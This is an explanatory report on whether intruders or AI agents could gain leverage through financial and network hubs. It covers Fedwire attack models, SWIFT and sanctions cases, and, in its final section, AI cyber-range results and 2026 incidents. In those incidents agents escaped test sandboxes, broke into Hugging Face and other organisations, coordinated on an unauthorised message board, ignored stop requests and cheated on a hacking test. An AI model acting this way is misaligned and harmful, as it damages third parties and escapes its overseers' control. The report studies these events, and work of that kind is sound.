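The results also change if other banks react. In a second version, a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than they ever did in 2018. This deprives other banks of money, and some of them stop too. This hoarding barely increases the number of impaired banks, because a bank that stops paying also protects its own balance. But the total value of payments not made, including those the attacked bank failed to send, could exceed 2.5 times America's daily economic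 output.

That comparison sounds more alarming than it should. Fedwire carried an average of $2.85 trillion a day in 2018, about 35 times daily output, so 2.5 times daily output is roughly 7 percent of a normal day's payments. Most of the missing payments were transfers between banks, which the banks might settle later or by other means. Excluding the attacked bank's own payments, the missing payments averaged about three-quarters of a day's output.

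Longer attacks are more dangerous. The amount impaired banks would need to return to their thresholds grew from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth, when 37 percent of banks would have had negative balances. The economists assumed that nobody stepped in, although a central bank would almost certainly lend during a five-day attack.

They also tested attacks that avoid the largest banks. On 23 of 250 business days, an attack on some group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired one of the five largest banks. Including the American branches of foreign banks, which are often small but send large payments, raised this to 180 days. An attacker would have needed to know which banks to choose and, on some days, to break into hundreds of them.

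The effect of an attack also depends on market conditions at the time. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, ran the model on data from 2020. In their simulation, an attack in late February or early March, as markets reacted to the pandemic, would have had about 50 percent more effect than one during the rest of the year. The effect began to shrink in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of money for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks.

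### A real attack on a banking supplier

An attack on a technology company that connected more than 50 banks and other institutions to Fedwire allows a partial check on the model. The company found intruders in its network and took its own systems offline for several days. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), economists at the Federal Reserve, studied the attack in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* using confidential payment records. They do not name the company or give the dates.

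Its customers could still reach Fedwire through a website or by telephone, but both were slow. A caller could usually order only three payments at a time, and staff needed authorisation in advance. On the first day of the attack, 74 percent of the customers sent at least one payment, compared with 93 percent on a normal day.

Kotidis and Schreft compared payments from the company's customers with payments that other banks sent to the same recipients. They estimate that the attack cut the value of the customers' payments by 46 percent on the first day. These customers normally sent only 0.7 percent of the value on Fedwire:

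0.46 × 0.7 percent = 0.32 percent of all Fedwire payments

The customers' total payments fell by 72 percent from the same day a week earlier. Using that figure instead would raise the result to about 0.5 percent, which is still small. If the customers had found no other way to pay, the result would have been the full 0.7 percent.

As the model predicts, the customers' balances at the Federal Reserve then rose, by 16 percent relative to those of other banks. Banks that normally received payments from them ran short of money. Small banks with low balances became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, some larger banks borrowed from other lenders, and the largest used their own reserves.

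The shortage spread no further. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the company's customers sent 13 percent of their first day's payments by value after the usual close. As the day went on, they also sent larger payments first, so that each slow message moved more money. The banks that had run short also paid late, but the amount they sent did not fall significantly. The company restored service on the last day, which cut the disruption by 62 percent. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) add in the published version that large banks coped better.

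Eisenbach and colleagues cite this study as confirmation of their model's main dynamics. It supports the mechanism, in which a bank that cannot send payments drains money from others, but gives little support to the model's numbers. A typical top-five bank sends about 10 percent of Fedwire payments, roughly 14 times as much as all the company's customers combined. Workarounds that got a few dozen banks through the week might not work for a bank that sends hundreds of billions of dollars a day.

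The most worrying scenario in the model is an attack on a supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks, which would impair banks holding 60 percent of assets, including the supplier's customers. The real attack involved a supplier of roughly that kind and did much less harm, but the very largest banks did not use the supplier, and the people affected improvised, which the model does not allow. In the hoarding version of the model, a bank that runs short stops paying, but in the real attack banks borrowed and kept paying, perhaps because the shortage was small and the Federal Reserve was visibly ready to help.

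Kotidis and Schreft explain that the banks in their study could not realistically protect themselves by using two suppliers, because rival systems are expensive and do not work together. Cheap, clumsy alternatives, such as a telephone line to Fedwire, protected them instead.

### What an intruder could direct

None of these failures gave anyone control. The CrowdStrike fault crashed computers but did not let an outsider run them, which CrowdStrike says independent reviewers confirmed. In the New York Fed's model, the money that piles up still belongs to the attacked bank. In *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers*, Chang, Dice and colleagues (2025) modelled catastrophic attacks on such providers and found that losses could reach about 60 times those from routine incidents, with most of the loss coming from interrupted business.

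Accidental outages are not evidence of whether an intruder could control many organisations through a shared supplier, because nobody directs a system that has broken down. What an intruder could do depends on what the supplier is authorised to do for its customers. Through a company that only cools a data centre, an intruder could stop the computers inside but not operate them. A company that sends payments for banks can be used to steal from them, as thieves did through C&M Software in Brazil. The supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied had similar connections to Fedwire, so an intruder who learned to send instructions through it, rather than just shut it down, might have been able to forge payments from dozens of banks, within each bank's limits.

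Software suppliers can give an intruder access to even more organisations. In 2020 hackers whom the United States linked to Russian intelligence hid code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. About 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers spied on only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and went undetected for months. Breaking into every customer would have taken far more work and made discovery more likely. Even so, one of their chosen targets, the security firm FireEye, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. It traced the intrusion to the update, and within days the American government had ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect the software.

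## The record of states using network hubs as weapons

A government can order a shared supplier in its own country to hand over records or drop a customer. Most companies obey, so the government rarely has to break in. Several states have used hubs against adversaries this way, sometimes with enough effect to count as strategic leverage.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the best-known theory of how states use network hubs as weapons. It responds to an older view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that no single country can easily coerce the rest because the global economy has many centres and countries depend on one another.

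### Why networks grow hubs

Suppose four correspondent banks serve 100 small banks. Bank A has 60 customers, B has 20, and C and D have 10 each. In a simple model called preferential attachment, each new small bank chooses a correspondent with a probability equal to that correspondent's share of existing customers, so the first is six times as likely to choose A as D. After 100 new banks have joined, A would have 120 customers on average and D would have 20.

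The largest bank's share stays at 60 percent in this example, but it can grow if users benefit from each other's presence. SWIFT grew partly for this reason. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to avoid depending on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. According to Farrell and Newman, its users had grown from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A bank that wanted to leave would have had to persuade thousands of others to leave with it.

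The founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but they also created something governments could use. Farrell and Newman describe two ways to use a hub. The "panopticon effect" lets a state observe what passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. The "chokepoint effect" lets a state deny an adversary access. A state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner act.

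### Two tests of the theory

Governments first asked SWIFT for its records in 1992, when the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, wanted to trace criminal payments. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia, which made refusing especially hard, and it secretly supplied data for years. In 2012 the United States and the EU also used SWIFT against Iran by getting it to cut off Iranian banks.

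The internet gave the United States similar opportunities, because much of the world's traffic passed through American companies. American intelligence agencies collected foreigners' data from those companies and tapped Google's internal links without its knowledge. But American governments mostly avoided cutting other countries off. They had few legal ways to force technology companies to do so, and they thought an open internet served American interests.

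These differences fit the theory, but two cases centred on one country are a weak test, and Farrell and Newman call the exercise a "plausibility probe". SWIFT's disconnection of Iranian banks in 2018 fits less well. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might struggle to use SWIFT as a chokepoint if the EU opposed it, since SWIFT is in Belgium. But SWIFT disconnected the banks under threat of American sanctions while the EU objected. Washington's ability to punish SWIFT and the banks that own it mattered more than jurisdiction over SWIFT's location.

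### How dollar clearing extends American law

Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Korean manufacturer $1 million. Neither company has an office in the United States, but their banks hold dollars at correspondent banks in New York.

| Step | Where it happens | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Turkish bank debits the importer and instructs its correspondent | Turkey | Little directly |
| The correspondent compares the names with the Treasury's sanctions list | New York | Require it to freeze or reject the payment |
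| The correspondent pays the Korean bank's correspondent through CHIPS or Fedwire | United States | Punish American banks that let a forbidden payment through |
| The Korean bank credits the manufacturer | South Korea | Threaten the bank's access to dollars |

This process, called dollar clearing, brings the payment under American law even though the goods never enter the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking that law by handling payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion, and regulators barred it from some dollar clearing for a year.

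Secondary sanctions reach payments that do not involve dollars at all. The United States tells a foreign bank that if it serves a listed customer, it may lose its own accounts in America, even if the business is in euros and legal where the bank operates. Suppose the customer brings the bank $5 million a year and its dollar business brings $500 million. If serving the customer creates even a 2 percent chance of losing one year's dollar business, the expected loss is:

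0.02 × $500 million = $10 million

A bank threatened with losing access to the US financial system drops the targeted customer, and it may drop others who look similar. The threat works much less well on a bank that does little business in dollars. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun for dealing with Iranian banks, but Kunlun kept handling Iranian payments for years.

### Iran after 2012

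Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved wording that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT, and in March the EU barred SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them within days. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that summer, and the United States pressed Asian buyers to cut their purchases. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

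The economist Orkideh Gharehgozli estimated in 2017 that sanctions had lowered Iran's output by more than 17 percent over three years. She compared Iran with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path before the sanctions. This method cannot separate the effect of losing access to SWIFT from the effects of the oil embargo or of mistakes Iran's government made at the same time.

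Iran did make concessions. It limited its enrichment of uranium and shipped most of its enriched stock abroad in return for sanctions relief, including restored access to SWIFT, which was a key part of the nuclear agreement. During the talks in July 2015, its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said the deal would depend on whether the United States wanted to lift the sanctions. Iran kept its missiles, and the United States accepted some enrichment, which it had earlier opposed.

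The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, but this time it did not get a better deal. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent. By 2024 it was selling roughly 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, mostly to China, often on tankers that hid their location. Iranian exporters had also rerouted goods after export sanctions in 2008. The economist Jamal Ibrahim Haidar found that about two-thirds of the non-oil exports that seemed to disappear then had gone to other countries.

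### Russia after 2022

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. It added three more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. It left Gazprombank connected because European companies paid for Russian gas through it. A state that controls a chokepoint may therefore be reluctant to close it completely.

Payments with the excluded banks fell sharply. Economists Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch examined records from TARGET2, then the euro area's system for large payments, and found that exclusion from SWIFT reduced transactions more than any other financial sanction on Russian banks. The records do not cover business that moved into yuan or to banks outside the system, so Russia's total loss was smaller than the measured fall.

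Estimates of lost trade usually come from a gravity model, whose simplest form is:

expected trade = constant × exporter's economy × importer's economy ÷ distance

Economists compare actual trade with what such a model predicts without sanctions. Crozet and Hinz did this for the milder sanctions on Russia that began in 2014, together with Russia's retaliation. They estimated that the countries involved lost exports worth $4 billion a month, with 45 percent of the loss falling on those imposing sanctions. Data on French exporters suggested that difficulty getting trade finance was an important cause. Using a hub as a weapon can therefore hurt its owner's side nearly as much as the target.

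The largest single sanction in 2022 was against Russia's central bank. Western governments immobilised about $300 billion, roughly half of its reserves, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. They could do this because those reserves were entries on ledgers that Russia did not control. No foreign government could freeze Russia's gold, because it was in Russian vaults.

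In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on Russia's reserves indefinite, but its leaders could not agree to lend the money to Ukraine, partly because Belgium feared legal claims and Russian retaliation. They agreed instead that the EU would borrow €90 billion for Ukraine.

Russia's economy held up much better than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that it would shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 percent. The central bank restricted moving money out of the country, high oil prices brought in revenue, and trade shifted towards China, India and Turkey. The yuan's share of Russia's export earnings rose from less than 1 percent before the invasion to about a third by the end of 2023.

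The United States then threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Large Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Chinese exports to Russia fell in the spring of 2024. Traders turned to smaller banks and to middlemen who charged for the risk. The sanctions made trade slower and more expensive, but Russia was still fighting in Ukraine at the end of 2025, almost four years after the invasion.

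### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. It has 125 member countries, not including the United States or Israel. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials. The court has no oil, gold or central bank to fall back on under sanctions.

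By August 2026 the United States had sanctioned nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president and a senior prosecution lawyer*. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering her. Realtid's *Stängda konton*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that European banks also closed officials' accounts, although American rules did not necessarily bind them. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that such firms fear losing access to American banks.

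On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One of the temporary permits the Treasury also issued allows, until 7 April 2027, certain payments needed to run the court or end its contracts, including salaries, rent and member states' contributions, according to Libnanews' *CPI*.

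The permit is also a bargaining tool. According to Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), the State Department said the permit gives the court's members time to address American concerns, and that the department can adjust it depending on their progress. The department can therefore increase or reduce the pressure by changing the permit's dates.

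The court has been preparing for the permit to expire. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, citing the news site JusticeInfo, reports that the court has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid part of its employees' 2026 salaries in advance. Japan, the court's largest contributor, paid its annual share early. Banking is harder to replace, and Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump* reports that Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights want the European Central Bank to open an account for the court, which they say the bank's statute allows.

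US pressure on the International Criminal Court has affected more than its bank accounts. Seven countries announced within a year that they would leave, and Chad cited the United States in its decision, according to AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*. A partner organisation withdrew over the sanctions, delaying a medical project for victims by more than a year. Some member states want to negotiate, and diplomats have discussed ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. But the court says it will continue its work, and the trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte opened on 30 November.

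American courts could still limit the campaign. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that Trump had the authority to issue his order, but let the ICC judges pursue their claim that Rubio had acted arbitrarily, according to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*. The federal judge also ruled that the order could not be used to punish people for submitting evidence to the ICC.

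The ICC similarly depends on obedience. It can issue a warrant for a president, but it has no police force, so a member state has to make the arrest.

### Cables, satellites and cloud accounts

Roughly 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic, according to a figure cited by Farrell and Newman. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and interrupted much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Countries with many cables can usually reroute traffic, but small islands often cannot. When ships cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu Islands in February 2023, residents had to rely on a slow radio link for weeks.

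A state can license and tap the undersea cables that land on its coast. Anyone with a ship and an anchor can break a cable, even without access to a network. The legal response can be weak. Finnish officers boarded the tanker Eagle S in December 2024 after five power and data cables were damaged in the Gulf of Finland, but a Helsinki court dismissed the case in 2025 because the damage occurred outside Finland's territorial waters.

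Satellite links are easier to control through software. Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by SpaceX. Russian units used smuggled Starlink terminals until February 2026, when SpaceX began to admit only terminals that Ukraine had registered. Many Russian units then lost their connection. The software change affected the fighting within days, but SpaceX owned the satellites and was working with the Ukrainian government.

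Cloud software gives its suppliers similar power over customers far away. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and office services, though no Indian law required it to. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The refinery kept operating during the suspension.

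### Governments that switch off the internet

Governments can also cut their own people off from the internet. On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks went offline within about an hour. The government could compel the providers without hacking them because they held Egyptian licences and their equipment and staff were in Egypt.

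Access Now, a digital rights organisation, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, a record at the time. Myanmar and India accounted for more than half of them. The count shows that the practice is routine, but it is a poor measure of how many people lost access, because a district shutdown counts the same as a national one and the total includes blocks on single services such as a messaging app.

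Newer technology makes territory somewhat less important. When Iran's government cut off nearly all internet access in January 2026, some people could still connect through smuggled Starlink terminals, though the authorities tried to jam the signals and threatened people who owned the terminals.

Shutting down the internet or blocking social media does not reliably make people obey. The Egyptian protests grew while the network was off, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011, nine days after the government restored it. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media services. Young people already angry about corruption protested, police killed some of them, and the prime minister resigned within a week of the ban.

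### Nexperia and rare earths

A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia tested what happens when legal authority and physical possession are in different countries. Nexperia, which is headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, China, cuts and packages about 70 percent of the finished chips.

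On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's technology would move to China. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the Chinese chief executive and placed almost all the shares under a custodian's control. Within about a week, Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had formally lost control of the company.

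But China forbade the Dongguan plant to export its chips, and the plant's managers told employees they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands. Headquarters stopped sending wafers, so neither side had the whole production line. Honda halted a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned they might have to do the same. China began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

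In February 2026, the judges in the court case ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended. In March, China's commerce ministry complained that headquarters had disabled the office accounts of employees in China. Blocking the accounts could make the factory harder to run, but it could not give headquarters control of the machines or make the workers ship the chips.

China has a stronger position in rare earths, metals used in magnets for car motors, missiles and many other machines. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a plant in Chicago for a week.

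In July, the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal in which China promised to approve more rare-earth exports. China announced much wider export controls in October. Three weeks later, the two governments agreed that China would suspend those controls for a year, while the United States would halve one of its tariffs and suspend a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. China had forced the United States, the world's largest economy, to change its policies, which is strategic leverage.

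China's power came from owning the refineries and from customs officers who stopped goods at the border, and it would have been almost as great with paper licences. An intruder could not gain the same power by breaking into the ministry's computers, though he might hold up shipments for a few days by deleting licences, or let some through by forging them. China's power also weakens as buyers find other sources. The American government responded by investing in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteeing it a minimum price.

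### A hub without a state behind it

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. This definition does not require the actor to be a state. Farrell and Newman, however, write of states with political authority over the hub, and every success described above depended on such authority.

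An intruder could most plausibly do without jurisdiction over a hub when the aim is surveillance. Secretly reading people's messages doesn't require their obedience, and the access can last as long as it stays hidden. American officials said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, collected call records and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. China denies this. If the officials are right, the hackers obtained some of the panopticon effect inside a country where China has no jurisdiction. They still needed a government or another organisation able to use what they learned.

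Cutting off a large target is much harder. If an intruder had disconnected the same Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012 without any government's approval, SWIFT's engineers would have tried to reconnect them, and other banks could have taken instructions by telephone in the meantime. In the attack on an American payments supplier that Kotidis and Schreft studied, the affected banks kept paying through slow substitutes because everyone wanted to help. Iran's banks could not do the same on a large scale because other banks feared punishment for helping them and so enforced the cutoff, even though an intruder could have caused an identical technical disconnection.

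Small targets get less help. HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014. The mosque later discovered that it was listed under a terrorism category in World-Check, a database banks use to screen customers. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database, apologised and paid damages in 2017. Nobody had hacked the database, but a false entry like this could keep a charity or small company from getting a bank account for years, since banks often don't explain why they refuse a customer. An intruder who added thousands of such entries, or one for a large company, would probably be noticed much sooner.

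An intruder might also try to use a government's authority, for example by forging evidence that led officials to sanction an innocent company. Officials and banks would then enforce the sanctions, believing the order to be genuine. This could work against a company with few allies in government, but a major state could use its own diplomats, intelligence agencies and trade to contest the claim.

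An anonymous intruder would also find it hard to bargain. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 because the governments it was dealing with could lift the sanctions and had reasons to keep their word, though the American withdrawal three years later showed that even this assurance was weak. An intruder would first have to prove to Iran that he had caused the disconnection, and Iran would then have as much reason to doubt his promises as a ransomware victim has to doubt a gang's.

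## Tests and incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by itself, using a computer to do things such as open files, run code and send messages. Many people now do their jobs almost entirely on a computer, so an agent may be able to do a great deal of paid work, though it has no territory or police.

### Jobs that people can do from home

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. They used surveys describing the usual working conditions in nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 criteria, for example if most of its workers were outdoors every day or if driving, repairing equipment or serving the public was a very important part of the job.

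The remaining occupations account for 46 percent of American wages. If everyone works the same hours, the average job on the list pays about 45 percent more than the average job off it:

(0.46 ÷ 0.37) ÷ (0.54 ÷ 0.63) = 1.45

Dingel and Neiman estimate that 37 percent of American jobs can be done at home. They call this an upper bound, because their method excludes only jobs that clearly cannot be done there. It counts 98 percent of teachers as able to work from home, and excluding teachers would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time American workers did any work at home on an average day. In poorer countries, the share of jobs that can be done at home may be only half as large.

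### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on paid freelance work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test has 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis by freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good.

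In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. Agents could originally spend up to $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticise its drafts. Newer models have come out since July, so the best score is probably higher now.

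If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 in computing ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average project's price of about $630. The real cost was lower because many projects stayed under the limit. But a client would also have to identify the roughly one in six results that were acceptable, which can be hard. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

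The index leaves out projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to assess. Its 15.8 percent is also a share of freelance projects, whereas Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent is a share of whole jobs, most of which include meetings, work with colleagues and many different tasks. Multiplying the two figures would therefore not give the share of American jobs that AI can do.

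### Remote work and authority

People could do 97 percent of legal jobs and 87 percent of management jobs from home, but only 6 percent of jobs in protective services such as policing, according to Dingel and Neiman's method. A judge can hear a case by video and sign the order at home. People have to obey the order because the state appointed her, so an identical one drafted by a freelancer or an AI would not be binding.

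Some remote workers hold authority, such as a clerk who releases a bank's payments. The employer gives that authority to a particular person and can withdraw it. An agent could get it if the employer chose to trust the agent, or it could take over the clerk's login. Being good at office work would help an agent gain the employer's trust, but taking over the login depends on being able to break into networks.

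### Simulated attacks on company networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks, to measure how well AI can break into networks. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

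A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than they seem to. The longer trend is clearer. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend.

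A real company would be harder to attack. On the ranges, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is looking for it, and setting off an alarm costs it nothing. In July AISI wrote that its ranges still had no active defenders. Suppose that a model which succeeds 60 percent of the time meets a security team with a 5 percent chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps:

0.6 × 0.95³² = 12 percent

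So even modest defences would protect a company most of the time. But an attacker who tried 100 such companies would get into about 12, and running a model 100 times is much easier than hiring 100 hackers.

The exercise also ends when the model has taken over the network, whereas a thief would still have to make money from it. The group that robbed Bangladesh Bank had working credentials but kept only a small part of the money it tried to transfer. A model on a cyber range can get full marks without finding a buyer for what it steals, and without facing a bank that can freeze a payment or a court that can order its return.

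### Asking people for money

An agent that needs a person's approval might try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led from AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

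The 2,888 participants chatted by text with the AI or a canvasser, or had a neutral conversation about something else. Each could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the neutral group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

The AI's advantage may come largely from the amount it writes. In earlier experiments on political opinions, its replies averaged 294 words, while those of elite debaters averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

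The result is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not beat trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. But giving away 21p of an unexpected bonus barely goes against anyone's interests, and many people are glad to help a children's charity. In the canvassing firm's real campaigns, donors gave about £36.50 each (£824,297 from 22,583 people). The experiment did not test sums that large, or requests to break a rule. A bank clerk who gets an odd request to release a payment could lose her job if she agrees, and she can ask colleagues before deciding.

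Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI may be unable to reach the people it needs to persuade, because many platforms check who their users are, and few people outside a paid study will chat with a stranger for ten minutes. An agent with money could bribe someone instead of persuading them, as the thieves did at C&M Software in Brazil.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data that had its own security staff. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without being told to, escaped their closed test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems.

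Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in two and a half days and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

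Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator access to a group of machines. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July after a security alert, and the next day it linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. It later quarantined the model that had done most of the damage.

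OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done, and they worked at its offices for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They divided up the work and shared what they found, though OpenAI says they also got in each other's way and that some ignored requests to stop blocking the others. The incident bears on Karnofsky's picture of many copies working together.

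The agents could run any code they chose on some of Hugging Face's machines, which gave them control of those machines. They also showed some ability to recover from a setback. OpenAI had found a security problem in early July, before the attack, and rebuilt the affected service on 8 July, but the agents were back on the internet the same day. OpenAI could still stop them because it controlled the computers on which their model ran, a weakness that a hidden headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes would not have.

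The agents were trying to raise their score on the hacking test. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they continued because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their score.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's later reviews found more cases. On 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, a month after finding the incident, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Mediafax also reports that an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September.

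| Incident | What the agents reached | How long OpenAI took to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Public and private files, but no personal data about individuals | 54 days |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 41 production machines and four private code repositories | Eight days from the start of the attack |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | A public chatbot | About 15 minutes |

OpenAI noticed the September incident much faster but was slow to act on it. A person began looking at the alert within three minutes, but the agent kept running for about two and a half hours after it reached the chatbot. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models.

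Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems in 122 test runs, so at most 16 percent of the runs included one. In one case, the maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes go into it, refused malicious code. Sign-off worked here, but it might have failed if the code had looked harmless or the maintainer had been in a hurry.

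By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records and expected the search to take months, so the number of known cases will probably grow even if the agents' behaviour improves.

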